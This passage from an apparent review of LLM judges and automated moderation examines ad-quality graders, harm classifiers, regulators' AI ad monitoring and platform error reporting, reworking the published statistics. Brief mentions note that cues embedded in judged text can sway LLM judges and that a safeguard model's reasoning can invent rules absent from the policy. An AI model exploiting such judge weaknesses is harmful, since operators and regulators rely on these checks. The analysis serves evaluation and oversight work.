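The most useful study for anyone building a gate is *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025). It describes a system that writes search advertisements for an online shop and a second system, AutoEval-Main, that grades them. Three of the four authors work for Amazon and the fourth was an intern there, so the company was evaluating its own tools.

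Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, wrote 12 headlines and three descriptions for each of 10,000 search keywords, or 150,000 ads in total. The system gave the model details of products from the shop's own search results. An earlier version found product details differently and confused ice hockey with a fashionable drinking cup, an error the researchers call the "Stanley Cup problem". Reviewers rejected 15% of the output in that version's trial.

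For the main test, people reviewed all 150,000 ads against guidelines agreed with the marketing team and rejected 2.79%. Nearly half of the rejections were for irrelevance to the keyword, 22% for being too specific, 14% for exaggerated claims and 7% for mentioning sales. The reviewers found no safety problems.

AutoEval-Main first applies rules that check for offensive language, words such as "discounts", and ads that are too similar to others for the same keyword. An LLM judge then scores the remaining ads from 0 to 5 on relevance and on generality. A general ad for "birthday gifts" isn't limited to gifts for children. Neither score covers tone of voice, so the study only partly tests brand fit.

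AutoEval-Main agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of the ads. Liu and colleagues also report both kinds of disagreement, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| Share of all ads | AutoEval-Main rejects | AutoEval-Main accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reject | 1.26% | 1.53% | 2.79% |
| People accept | 8.90% | 88.31% | 97.21% |
| Total | 10.16% | 89.84% | 100% |

The system caught about 45% of the rejected ads (1.26 of every 2.79). This calculation works only if all the figures are shares of the same total. The 1.53% and the 8.90% add up to the total disagreement of 10.43%, so both must be shares of all 150,000 ads, as the 2.79% is. Liu and colleagues call the 1.53% a false positive rate, which would usually mean a share of the bad ads alone and would imply that the system caught more than 98% of them.

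AutoEval-Main rejected about 9% of the ads that people had accepted, and these made up seven out of eight of its rejections. Used as a gate, it would have reduced the share of bad ads from 2.79% to 1.70%. Accepting every ad would have produced 97.21% agreement with people, and AutoEval-Main's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at only 0.16. Liu and colleagues report that the system costs 1/200 as much as human review and takes 1/42 of the time, but a company that replaced its reviewers with it would publish more than half of the ads they used to stop.

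### What a stricter threshold costs

Liu and colleagues tried several versions of the judge on the same ads. The table converts their results into catch rates and false alarm rates.

| What the judge scored | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, without product details | 45% | 36% | 63% |
| Relevance, with product details | 44% | 19% | 80% |
| Relevance of at least 2, generality of at least 3 | 45% | 9% | 90% |
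| Relevance of at least 3, generality of at least 3 | 49% | 16% | 83% |
| Relevance of at least 4, generality of at least 3 | 65% | 36% | 64% |

Giving the judge product details roughly halved its false alarm rate and left its catch rate almost unchanged. This is encouraging for operators, since supplying a catalogue is much easier than building a better judge.

Raising the relevance threshold from 2 to 4 caught another fifth of the bad ads but also rejected another 27% of the good ones, or about 47 good ads for each extra bad one caught. If the shop had the same error rates, the stricter setting would stop five or six more bad posts a week and hold back about 260 more good ones. Few owners would accept that to avoid an irrelevant headline. Choosing the threshold by agreement, however, favours the lenient setting, which misses more than half of the bad ads.

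The reviewers made mistakes too. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of the reviewers' verdicts and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. They combine these into an overall error rate of 3.71% and conclude that the labels are trustworthy. But if the two rates hold for all 150,000 ads, the reviewers would have correctly rejected about 3,000 ads and wrongly accepted about 4,400. That means they would have caught only around 40% of the unacceptable ads, and the true base rate of unacceptable ads would be nearly 5%.

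These estimates depend heavily on the 3%, which is rounded and comes from a sample of unstated size. Even so, the judge's 45% catch rate was measured against fallible reviewers, and some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct. The published figures don't show how many. The judge's true catch rate could be as low as 9% or as high as 85%. Anyone repeating the study would learn more by rechecking the ads on which the judge and the reviewers disagreed, along with a random sample of those they both accepted.

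### Updating the rubric

Grading standards also change. The shop's owner may tire of puns, or learn from reading 200 posts that she dislikes something she never thought to mention. Researchers call this criteria drift. Liu and colleagues built a second system, AutoEval-Update, to keep the judge's instructions current.

It selects a small set of ads, which people and the judge grade separately. A more capable model, the critic, reads the cases where they disagree, looks for causes such as an ambiguous criterion, and rewrites the instructions. The process repeats until performance reaches a target or stops improving, and an expert then reviews the final version. In the researchers' example, people would grade the ads for 1,000 keywords out of a daily batch of 20 million.

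Liu and colleagues simulated the process with old human labels and tested the new instructions on a separate sample, with modest results. The original instructions agreed with people on 68% of this sample, compared with 90% in the main test. Based on the published error rates, people had rejected at least a fifth of these ads, so a lenient judge gained much less agreement by accepting nearly all of them.

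Agreement rose to 73% when the system chose ads on which the judge had low confidence, and to 71% when it chose them at random. It fell to 67% when the system chose a varied set, although the study's text says all three methods improved on the original instructions. The published error rates all correspond to whole numbers of ads out of 174, which suggests that the test set was very small. If it had 174 ads, the judge made about six fewer errors with the best method than with the original instructions, a difference that could well be due to chance.

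The critic was worst at setting thresholds. Agreement was 52% when using the thresholds it proposed, compared with 67% to 71% when using thresholds that experts suggested. Liu and colleagues conclude that people should still set the thresholds. The shop's owner could let a model draft new criteria, but she should choose the threshold by testing it on posts she has labelled herself.

Liu and colleagues also ran a live trial, in which they randomly assigned 10,000 keywords to the new ads or to older ones written from templates. In the abstract they claim a click-through rate up to 9% higher. In their table of results, clicks rose by 8% on mobile phones and 9% on desktop computers. The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by ad appearances, rose by 0.04 and 0.24 percentage points, and neither change was statistically significant. Clicks rose mostly because the search engine showed the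 new ads more often. The trial compared two ways of writing ads, so it can't show whether the ads AutoEval-Main prefers do better than the ones it rejects. To test that, the company would have to publish some of the rejected ads as well.

### Ranking creative ideas

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) asked people which of two ideas they preferred and gave them no rubric, whereas Amazon's reviewers had guidelines to apply. All three authors work for Springboards.ai, which makes AI software for advertising creatives. They recruited 678 people in advertising, marketing and strategy through professional bodies. These practitioners made 11,012 comparisons between the ideas of 16 language models for 100 brands. The models had to write an insight of fewer than ten words, a campaign idea, or a "wild idea" meant to attract headlines.

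They found little difference between the models. From their choices, the researchers estimated that the top model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time. Three LLM judges, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then compared the same pairs under three sets of instructions. One set favoured clear strategy, another favoured surprise, and the third balanced creativity with craft. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

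The researchers ranked the models by people's choices and by each judge's choices, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The 27 correlations ranged from 0.04, for Gemini judging insights under the surprise instructions, to 0.63, for Claude judging wild ideas under the balanced instructions, with a median of 0.33. With only 16 models, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and only five of the 27 were higher.

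Bhat and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can't replace expert review, which seems right for choosing between these models. But the models are so close together that the practitioners' ranking is uncertain, and a second panel of experts might not reproduce it. For instance, Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among Britons and Australians. Even an excellent LLM judge could not match a ranking very closely if that ranking would change from one panel to the next.

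The benchmark also measures something different from what a gate checks. The practitioners weren't checking whether an idea followed a brand's rules, so an idea with a forbidden phrase could have won. The correlations also describe the average standing of whole models, while the outdoor shop has one agent and needs a verdict on each post.

In *Mirror in the Model*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement on banner advertisements. The researchers, most of them at Sony, compared GPT-4o's scores with those of 12 people for seven systems, including their own, and reported a rank correlation of 0.85. The seven systems varied far more in quality, which makes them easier to rank correctly. People's average scores for how well a banner emphasised the key information ranged from 1.72 to 4.39.

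The same judge might still be useless for screening out weak banners. GPT-4o gave the Sony system's banners an average of 4.97 out of 5 for emphasising key information, compared with 4.39 from people, so almost every banner got full marks on that criterion. The Sony system also used GPT-4o to create and revise its banners, which may have raised their scores. The new criteria didn't cover whether a logo was authentic, and the researchers replaced the logos by hand.

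All these judges are old by the standards of October 2026. Bhat and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o. Sawant's study appeared in August 2026 but used GLM-4 32B, a 2025 model. Liu and colleagues don't name their judge, but they published in June 2025. A current model may well catch more bad posts, so operators should measure their own judge before assuming that it misses half of them. New tests could draw on work such as *TASTE* (2026), which collects professional designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics. A stronger judge would not fix Amazon's problem of unreliable labels or settle a disagreement between two people about a joke.

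### Disagreement as error and as taste

When two reviewers disagree about a post, one of them may have misread it, or they may like different things. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases. They had 28 professionals from 13 countries compare AI-generated web pages, app designs, brand images, advertisements and product videos, and rate each item on how faithfully it followed the brief, how usable it was and how good it looked.

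The researchers report that agreement was consistently higher on following the brief than on visual appeal, though the main text doesn't give a separate figure for each. One reviewer found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another found it cheap. The raters mostly agreed when an item had unreadable text or a broken layout, but chose by taste when all the options were competent.

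Agreement also depended on the stage of the work. Kendall's W measures agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 for first ideas to 0.55 for final corrections, when raters were looking at details such as typography. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33 because every model produced a working page by the last stage.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that evaluators should preserve this disagreement instead of averaging it away. They work for Contra, a network of freelance creatives, and the raters were its members. A finding that AI companies need the opinions of many professionals is good for Contra's business, although that doesn't make it wrong. The study had only about five raters for each type of work and didn't test any automated judges.

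Its statistics also don't rule out ordinary error by the raters. The study gives 60 values of Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, one for each combination of model, type of work and stage. The median is 0.14, and only one value exceeds 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions. Each value covers a single model's output, so the items may not have differed much in quality. That would lower alpha, but so would careless rating.

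In *LogoDiffuser* (2026), online workers rated generated logos on text accuracy, match to a concept and design quality. Their agreement was close to chance on all three, with kappa between 0.01 and 0.03. The researchers call low agreement "expected and even desirable" because it reflects the diversity of human perception. That might be true of design quality, but whether a logo spells the requested word is a question of fact, and the workers agreed hardly any better on that. Careless rating is a likelier explanation than differences in perception, unless nearly every logo was spelled correctly, which would also lower kappa.

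Before treating its employees' disagreements as differences in taste, the shop can make the same comparison deliberately by mixing in some questions with known answers, such as whether a post names the right price. It can also show people some of the same posts again a few weeks later. An employee who gets the prices right and repeats her earlier verdicts on the jokes probably has a real preference, but if she contradicts those verdicts, her labels are mostly noise.

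### What the grader should predict

If reviewers still disagree because their tastes differ, the operator has to decide whose opinion the grader should predict. Taking a majority vote is common, but it discards information about how much reviewers disagree. If five employees all approve one post and only three of them approve another, both posts are labeled "acceptable", even though two employees didn't approve the second.

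A grader could instead predict the share of people who would approve. Hou, Kovashka and Li (2025) tested image models on this kind of task in *Leveraging Large Models for Evaluating Novel Content*. They collected 25 ratings for each of 100 advertisements and ran each of three small open models 25 times to imitate the group. For creativity, the best model's average ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's average ratings.

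The models were much worse at predicting which ads people would disagree about. The researchers asked them, and the larger GPT-4v, to rate the likely disagreement about each ad as low, middle or high. Only one correlation (0.24) between these ratings and the real spread of opinion was statistically significant across creativity, originality and how unusual the ad was. One model answered "middle" every time. These are older models too, but an operator that wants its judge to send divisive posts to a person should test whether the judge can identify them.

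The number of ratings per ad also matters. The best model's ratings of how unusual an ad was had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings when each ad had 25 of them. On another 300 ads with three ratings each, the correlation was 0.23. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from having fewer ratings, although people were also asked different questions about the two groups of ads. A company that collects only three ratings per post may blame its judge for errors in the ratings.

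For the outdoor shop, the choice is simpler because the owner has the final say on brand fit. The judge should predict her verdict, even if all her employees would disagree. It should predict the employees' verdicts only if she has handed the decision to them. What customers would like belongs under goal alignment.

The owner's inconsistency still limits how well any judge can score. Suppose she has a settled opinion on every post but gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random, because she is tired or reading too fast. If she labels the same posts twice, her two sets of verdicts will match on 82%, made up of the posts she gets right both times (81%) and those she gets wrong both times (1%). A judge that always matched her settled opinion would agree with either set on 90%. She can therefore estimate the best possible score by labelling a hundred posts twice, a month apart. If the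 judge is already close to that score, she will gain more from labelling carefully than from buying a better model.

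## Studies comparing graders with people on harm

The shop's owner has the final say on tone, but a post can be dangerous even if she approves it. A grader needs more knowledge to recognise some kinds of harm than others.

### Four kinds of harm

A grader can recognise some harmful content, such as a slur, a threat or advice to light a stove inside a tent, using only the post and some general knowledge.

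Graders can detect some other harms only by checking the facts. A product description that calls a helmet "certified for climbing" reads the same whether or not the helmet has a certificate, so the grader has to look it up. A grader would also have to check outside the text to catch a false report that a mountain road has reopened.

A third kind of harm is visible only in context. "Get buried in powder this weekend" is an ordinary ski slogan, but it becomes harmful if an avalanche has just killed four people at the resort in the photograph. A friendly post that names a customer invades her privacy if she didn't agree to it. In both cases the grader needs information about the world on the day of publication, which neither the post nor the catalogue contains.

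Finally, some harm is visible only across many artifacts. A grader that reads each email separately will pass forty reminders about an abandoned shopping basket, even though sending one person that many in a week puts pressure on them.

Tests of harm graders mostly use single items, so they measure harm that is visible in a single item. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They acknowledge that it leaves out the conversation threads needed to recognise bullying, the outside sources needed for fact-checking and the platform-wide activity needed to detect spam. A grader could do well on the benchmark and still miss most of the harm that an agent in a shop is likely to cause.

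### Fixed lists and written policies

To build a fixed-list classifier, developers choose a list of harms, such as hate, self-harm and sexual content, and train a model on examples labelled with those categories. The model can be small and fast. But it learns the definitions in training, so an operator who wants to add a category such as "encourages unroped climbing" has to label new examples and retrain it.

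A policy-reading model receives the written rules with each post and judges whether the post breaks them. The operator changes a rule by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, which anyone can download and run. Before labeling a post, the model writes out its reasoning, which an auditor can read. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy, so the auditor should check it against the policy.

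Policies change often enough for this difference to matter. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a test set of 50,000 social media posts in which a policy change altered the correct labels of 10,000. A classifier that had learned the old rules perfectly would mislabel a fifth of the set under the new rules. The paper's proposed system, CaseLaw, judges each new post by a vote among similar past decisions from a library. After a policy change, the operator edits the library without changing the models.

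Someone still has to write the policy that graders apply. Bluesky's is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is 26,000, according to Majumdar and colleagues. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search the web and draft a policy from a short description of the subject. In several subjects, graders using these drafts did about as well as graders using policy sections written by experts. A small shop could start from such a draft, though someone who understands gas stoves should read it.

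OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its reasoning model, and that running the model on every item is slow and expensive. Internally, it therefore uses small classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model reads. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a single small model with a fast mode for screening and a reasoning mode that applies a custom policy. Screening saves time and money, but the second grader never sees the harmful posts that the first one clears.

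In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, the open model Gemma 4 graded about 49 illustrated posts a minute with the full Bluesky policy. At that speed, grading the outdoor shop's 1,000 posts a week would take around 20 minutes, so the shop hardly needs to save time.

### Accuracy on shared tests

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), published in October of that year, gives results on two public test sets. It uses the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of rejections that are correct:

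F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

On a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for the much larger GPT-5. On ToxicChat, which contains people's requests to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below GPT-5's 81.0%.

In a third, internal test, the larger safeguard model was accurate on only 46.3% of items. OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's label matched the reference label under every policy. This scoring rule explains much of the drop. If a model is right with probability p on each of k policies, and its errors are independent, it is right on all of them with probability pᵏ. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, but a model would get 46.3% of items entirely right if it was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies,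 or 85.7% of the time on each of five. If errors cluster on difficult items, accuracy on each policy must be lower than these figures.

The model may also confuse similar rules when it reads many together, but the published results can't show how much this contributes. The 82.9% and 46.3% figures come from different data and use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of adding policies.

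A gate doesn't need to be completely accurate on every policy. If the model labels a dangerous post as a "false claim", the gate still blocks it. False alarms are a more serious problem because they add up across policies. If ten policies each wrongly reject a different 2% of acceptable posts, together they reject 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 on 1,000 random Bluesky posts from 2025. Members of their team labeled the posts under Bluesky's policy and judged 2.7% harmful. The published results on these posts are all consistent with 988 posts having been scored, 24 of them harmful, so the table shows the results as counts based on those numbers.

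| Grader | Harmful posts caught, of 24 | Harmless posts flagged, of 964 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5, reading the policy | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4, reading the policy | 16 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6, reading the policy | 14 | 31 |
| Llama 4, reading the policy | 20 | 46 |
| Llama Guard 4, using its own list | 10 | 104 |
| Llama Guard 4, reading the policy | 12 | 62 |
| Shieldstral, reading the policy | 23 | 315 |

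Llama Guard 4, a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained further on a fixed list of harms, caught half as many harmful posts as Llama 4 and raised more than twice as many false alarms. Giving it the Bluesky policy helped only a little. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Meta built Llama Guard 4 to screen conversations with AI models, and its list doesn't match Bluesky's. The fixed list isn't the only problem, since Shieldstral, which its developers trained to follow whatever policy it receives, flagged a third of the harmless posts.

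The test had only 24 harmful posts, too few to rank the better models. Gemini 3.5 caught 67% of them, with a margin of error of about 19 points. But the difference in false alarms between Gemini 3.5 and Llama Guard is far too large to be due to chance.

The mix of posts affects the scores as much as the choice of model does. Majumdar and colleagues also tested the models on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, 84% of which their annotators judged harmful. Gemini 3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 all had an F1 of 0.92 on these posts, compared with 0.60, 0.52 and 0.41 on the random posts. The harmful posts in the labelled set were easier to recognise, and there were few harmless ones to flag by mistake. An operator who picks a grader by its F1 on a set of mostly harmful posts will find that it does worse on an ordinary week's output.

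Adding the specific scope and exceptions of each label to the prompt roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing the models typical past decisions instead of these details worked about as well for Gemini 3.5, but it made Gemma 4 more than six times slower.

The posts most relevant to the shop came from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets, and the annotators found none of them harmful. Gemini 3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 flagged none when given the policy, while Llama Guard flagged 15% using its own list. At that rate, the shop would lose about 150 harmless posts a week. But with no harmful posts, this part of the test can't show whether any grader would detect dangerous advice in polished marketing copy.

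### Checking claims against evidence

To grade the factual claims in a post, a system has to separate them, retrieve evidence for each one and judge whether the evidence supports it. "Our recycled fleece weighs 300 grams and is the warmest we sell" contains three claims. The system can check the weight against the catalogue, the recycled material against the supplier's certificate and the warmth against test results, and the post fails if any claim is unsupported.

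Automated graders can miss many claims at the first step, which is finding them. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, looked for environmental claims in 7.7 million online ads. According to the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2026), one model removed ads with no green theme, a language model extracted any claims from the rest, and another step sorted the claims into absolute ones ("eco-friendly") and comparative ones ("greener"). About 87% of the ads the system flagged contained an environmental claim, but it found only 63% of the ads that had one. It did much better on explicit wording, finding 93% of the ads that used "plastic free". It did poorly on words such as "ethical", which experts interpret in different ways.

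The ASA counted claims without checking whether they were true, but its result also sets a limit for systems that do check. If a checker's first step finds 63% of the claims, and false claims are no easier to find than true ones, it can catch at most 63% of the false ones.

A grader without retrieval has to rely on memory. OpenAI asked gpt-oss-safeguard 4,000 short factual questions without internet access. The larger model answered 14% correctly and 82% incorrectly, so it almost never declined to answer. It isn't meant for answering questions, and judging a claim is a different task from producing a fact. But a model that guesses this readily shouldn't decide from memory whether a helmet has a certificate.

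A grader that has the right document can still mistake partial support for full support. The clothing company UNIQLO claimed "recycled materials" in an advertisement for fleece coats and jackets. Osborne Clarke's *ASA challenges unsubstantiated green claims in travel ads* reports that the ASA found this misleading because the evidence didn't show that the products were made entirely of recycled material. A grader that only searched the supplier's documents for the word "recycled" would have approved the ad.

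When the search finds nothing, the claim may be false, or the evidence may be somewhere the grader didn't look. If the gate passes such claims, the agent will publish invented awards, because no website will contradict them. If the gate rejects them, it will also block true statements that nobody has documented, such as "our staff tested this tent in Snowdonia". An operator should therefore count these claims separately and have someone investigate a sample. Counting them as supported would make the agent look more truthful than the evidence shows.

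Claim checking also misses what a post leaves out. In an earlier ASA study, about 48% of ads for alcohol-free drinks had a possible problem, almost always because they didn't clearly state the alcohol content, which can be up to 0.5%. Every claim in such an ad may be true, so a grader needs a list of required statements to catch the omission.

### Advertising rules as an outside standard

Advertising rules partly solve the problem of missing evidence by requiring advertisers to hold evidence for their claims. In the UK, absolute environmental claims need particularly strong evidence, and the ASA found that about three-quarters of the environmental claims it identified were absolute.

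In December 2025 the ASA ruled against Google ads by Nike, Superdry and Lacoste. Mishcon de Reya's *Why three fashion retailers' sustainable ads caught by AI-powered monitoring* quotes wording from the ads, including "Sustainable Materials", "Sustainable Style" and "Sustainable & elegant clothing". Chambers' *Greenwashing risks* explains that none of the ads made clear what "sustainable" meant. All three phrases could score highly for brand fit. The outdoor shop would be safer claiming "70% recycled polyester", with a supplier's certificate to prove it.

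The ASA has also tested whether a language model can apply such rules. For its *Pulse Report* (2025), the ASA gave a model the alcohol section of the UK advertising code, examples of past rulings and the principles its experts use. The model assessed nearly 6,000 ads from early 2025. Experts reviewed every ad it flagged and a sample of those it didn't. They found possible breaches in about 40% of the flagged ads and estimated that the model had caught about 65% of all ads with possible breaches.

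If the shop's gate did equally well in a week with 30 harmful posts, it would flag about 49 posts, 20 of them harmful, and miss the other ten harmful ones. Reading the flagged posts would take a little over an hour and a half. A gate this accurate is useful for finding problems but not reliable enough to replace the person who reads the posts.

The model did best on definite rules, such as the ban on health claims, and worst on rules that require interpretation, which the experts also found difficult. The experts judged 2% of the ads for alcoholic drinks very likely to break the rules and another 2% borderline, including some that hinted at a link between drinking and social success. Counting the borderline ads as violations would double the base rate.

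In a separate study of alcohol and gambling ads, the ASA allowed for a model's errors by giving it a wider threshold than the experts used. The model flagged people who might be under 30, and experts then decided whether they were, or seemed to be, under 25. The shop could treat numerical claims the same way. If its rules define "light enough for a child" as under one kilogram, the gate could refer anything over 900 grams to a person for review.

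These rules apply to an operator even when software wrote the ad. In one ruling, Google's automated tools had used an image of a model in an unbuttoned top in an ad for Stripe & Stare. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* explains that the advertiser was still primarily responsible. RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* describes a case in which another website automatically turned Golden Vape's eBay listing for e-cigarettes into a Google ad. The seller said it had never made or approved any Google ad, but the ASA still held it responsible.

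The law is less certain in the United States. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it is unsettled, but regulators are likely to treat an AI system's decisions as the company's own. Responsibility could depend on contracts with the software supplier, the type of harm and the legal framework a court applies. In any of these cases, the shop would be better off with a record of the evidence its agent used for each claim.

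The rules also change on fixed dates. Since September 27, 2026, an EU directive has banned many misleading environmental claims by businesses selling to consumers in the EU. A grader that works from a written policy needs new instructions from that date, and its earlier test results no longer measure how well it applies the current rules.

### Context and repetition

The Stripe & Stare case also shows why a grader needs information about where an ad will appear. The ASA considered the image irresponsible particularly because the ad ran on a gaming website. An agent that chooses both the image and the placement should submit them to the gate together.

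News requires a different check. Shortly before publication, the shop could have its agent search for accidents and weather warnings involving any place named in a post. The agent needs to repeat the search for posts already in the queue, because news can make a slogan that passed on Monday cruel by Wednesday. If a post names a private person and the grader can't find a record of their consent, it should stop the post.

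Harm spread across many artifacts usually leaves a pattern in the sender's records. heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025* reports that Google examines the age of advertisers' accounts, their behaviour and the patterns in their campaigns. The ASA plans to link ads from the same campaign so that reviewers can see them together. The shop can find these patterns more easily because it has the complete log. If it limits each customer to two marketing emails a week, an check of the log will catch every violation, provided the log links different addresses that belong to the same person.

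### How far moderators agree

Two members of Majumdar's team independently judged whether each of the 4,000 Bluesky posts was harmful, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.81. This is high, but many of the posts were easy to judge, since a quarter came from verified organisations and another quarter from material Bluesky had already labelled.

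Agreement was much lower on difficult cases. Two of the researchers annotated posts that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had labelled differently, judging which model had decided better, and their kappa fell to 0.27. For example, one model labelled a crude post about Christ as religious intolerance, and the other labelled it as merely rude. One annotator accepted both labels, while the other preferred intolerance. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude or safe, the annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

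These disagreements have a large effect on a grader's measured accuracy because harmful posts are rare. Gemini 3.5 flagged 29 of the random posts, and the annotators judged 16 of those harmful, a precision of 55%. If a second team judged four of the other 13 harmful too, precision would rise to 69%, even though only those four of the 988 labels had changed.

A single agreement figure can also hide differences between languages. Suppose two reviewers agree on 95% of the shop's English posts but only 75% of its Polish ones, and a tenth of the posts are Polish. Their overall agreement is 93%, so the poor Polish labels would be easy to miss. Models' performance also varies by language. On translations of a general knowledge test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 83.5% in German and 60.2% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning effort. OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't directly measure moderation,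 but the gap is a good reason to test a grader separately in each language.

Differences between groups are harder to measure. Majumdar and colleagues point out that errors may fall unevenly on the people who write posts or the people harmful posts target. The cause may be the model, the policy or the past decisions the model learned from. They didn't test for this, and their annotators were members of the research team, not professional moderators. If one group of readers finds a joke demeaning and another doesn't, a majority label will mostly reflect the group that supplied more annotators. An operator can check for this only by recruiting readers from the groups its posts concern and keeping each group's verdicts separate.

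Professional reviewers disagree as well. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, users can take a moderation decision to an outside dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong, so this figure isn't an error rate for moderation in general, but it does show that a platform's first decision is an unreliable reference label for contested posts.

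### What large moderation systems report

The DSA also requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Common templates for these reports first applied to the second half of 2025. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared eight platforms' reports with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions and found faults in every platform's data. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Facebook and Instagram submitted no records for two days in July and then caught up.

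The decision records contain only the actions that platforms took, so they leave out harmful posts that nobody acted on. Majumdar and colleagues' results suggest that there can be many such posts. They selected 1,000 posts that had no Bluesky label but closely resembled labelled ones, and their annotators judged 35% of them harmful. That share would be far lower among ordinary posts, but Bluesky's moderation also missed 21 of the 24 harmful posts in the random sample.

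Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, identify other weaknesses. All three work for Meta, which has to file these reports. The law doesn't define accuracy or require a platform to set a target for it in advance. The platform usually estimates its accuracy by auditing its own decisions, and its auditors may misunderstand a rule in the same way as its moderators.

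Researchers have proposed a check that doesn't require an audit. When a platform reverses a removal on the same evidence and under the same rules, it concedes that the removal was wrong. Successful appeals therefore give a minimum number of wrongful removals, however few people appeal. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes a million items and later restores 47,000. Its error rate is at least 4.7%, so it has missed a target of 3% unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves mistaken or made for some other reason. The proposal is theoretical, and the researchers did not test it on any platform's data.

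The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Calculating a minimum error rate from this figure would require the total number of decisions from which those reversals came and the reasons for the reversals. The outdoor shop can similarly use confirmed errors to find a minimum for missed harm. If readers report twelve posts and the owner confirms that nine were harmful, at least nine harmful posts got past the gate, even if her audit sample contained none.

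Google's advertising figures have a different gap, because Google can count only the violations it eventually identifies. Mir reports in *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025* that the company claims to have blocked more than 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them. If it blocked 1,000 bad ads in advance, found five more later and never noticed another 500, it could still report 99%, although it would have blocked only 66% of the bad ads before publication.

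The ASA publishes more about its errors, but only for particular studies. *Performance against our 2025 objectives* records that its Active Ad Monitoring system processed 59.6 million ads that year. The system collects ads, uses AI to select those relevant to a topic or likely to break a rule, and passes them to experts. Most of the 59.6 million ads were scanned but never reached an expert. The ASA used data science to identify 68 of the year's 298 published rulings.

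Correcting for the system's error rates can improve its estimates. In the environmental study, it flagged 61,000 of 7.7 million ads. Of those flags, 13% were false, and the system missed 37% of the ads with claims. Correcting for both errors raises the estimate to about 84,000 ads, or 1.1% of the total. For airline ads, the ASA reports finding only five clear breaches among about 140,000, after earlier rulings against misleading green claims. It doesn't report what share of breaches that search caught. If the system missed the same share as in the alcohol study, the total would still be only about eight. The count also excludes ads that were doubtful but not clearly in breach.

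## Controlled tests of LLM judges

When the shop's owner rejects a post that her LLM judge accepted, the judge may be too lenient in general, or the rubric's wording may have led it to accept this one. Comparing verdicts with human labels shows how often they disagree, but not why. In a controlled test, the tester looks for the cause by keeping the artifact fixed, changing one other thing and measuring how much the verdict changes. The tester might swap the order of two posts, reword the rubric, upgrade the judge or change the name of the supposed author. If the stove post scores 4 under one wording of the rubric and 2 under a paraphrase, the post itself can't explain the difference.

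Some tests instead alter the artifact slightly and run the same judge again. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) does this by changing how two answers look while trying to preserve their meaning. The test works only if the meaning does stay the same. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changes only spelling and punctuation, by fixed rules, but the researchers didn't check each altered text. Advertising copy would need that check, since one comma turns "No fuel needed" into "No, fuel needed". The judge reads the artifact as part of a prompt, so text inside the artifact may also influence the judge. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that cues added to the prompt could sway all nine models it tested.

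### Severity

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026), an independent researcher, measured the severity of 12 LLM judges, meaning how harshly each one scores on average. Each judge scored the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and added some exploratory tests afterwards.

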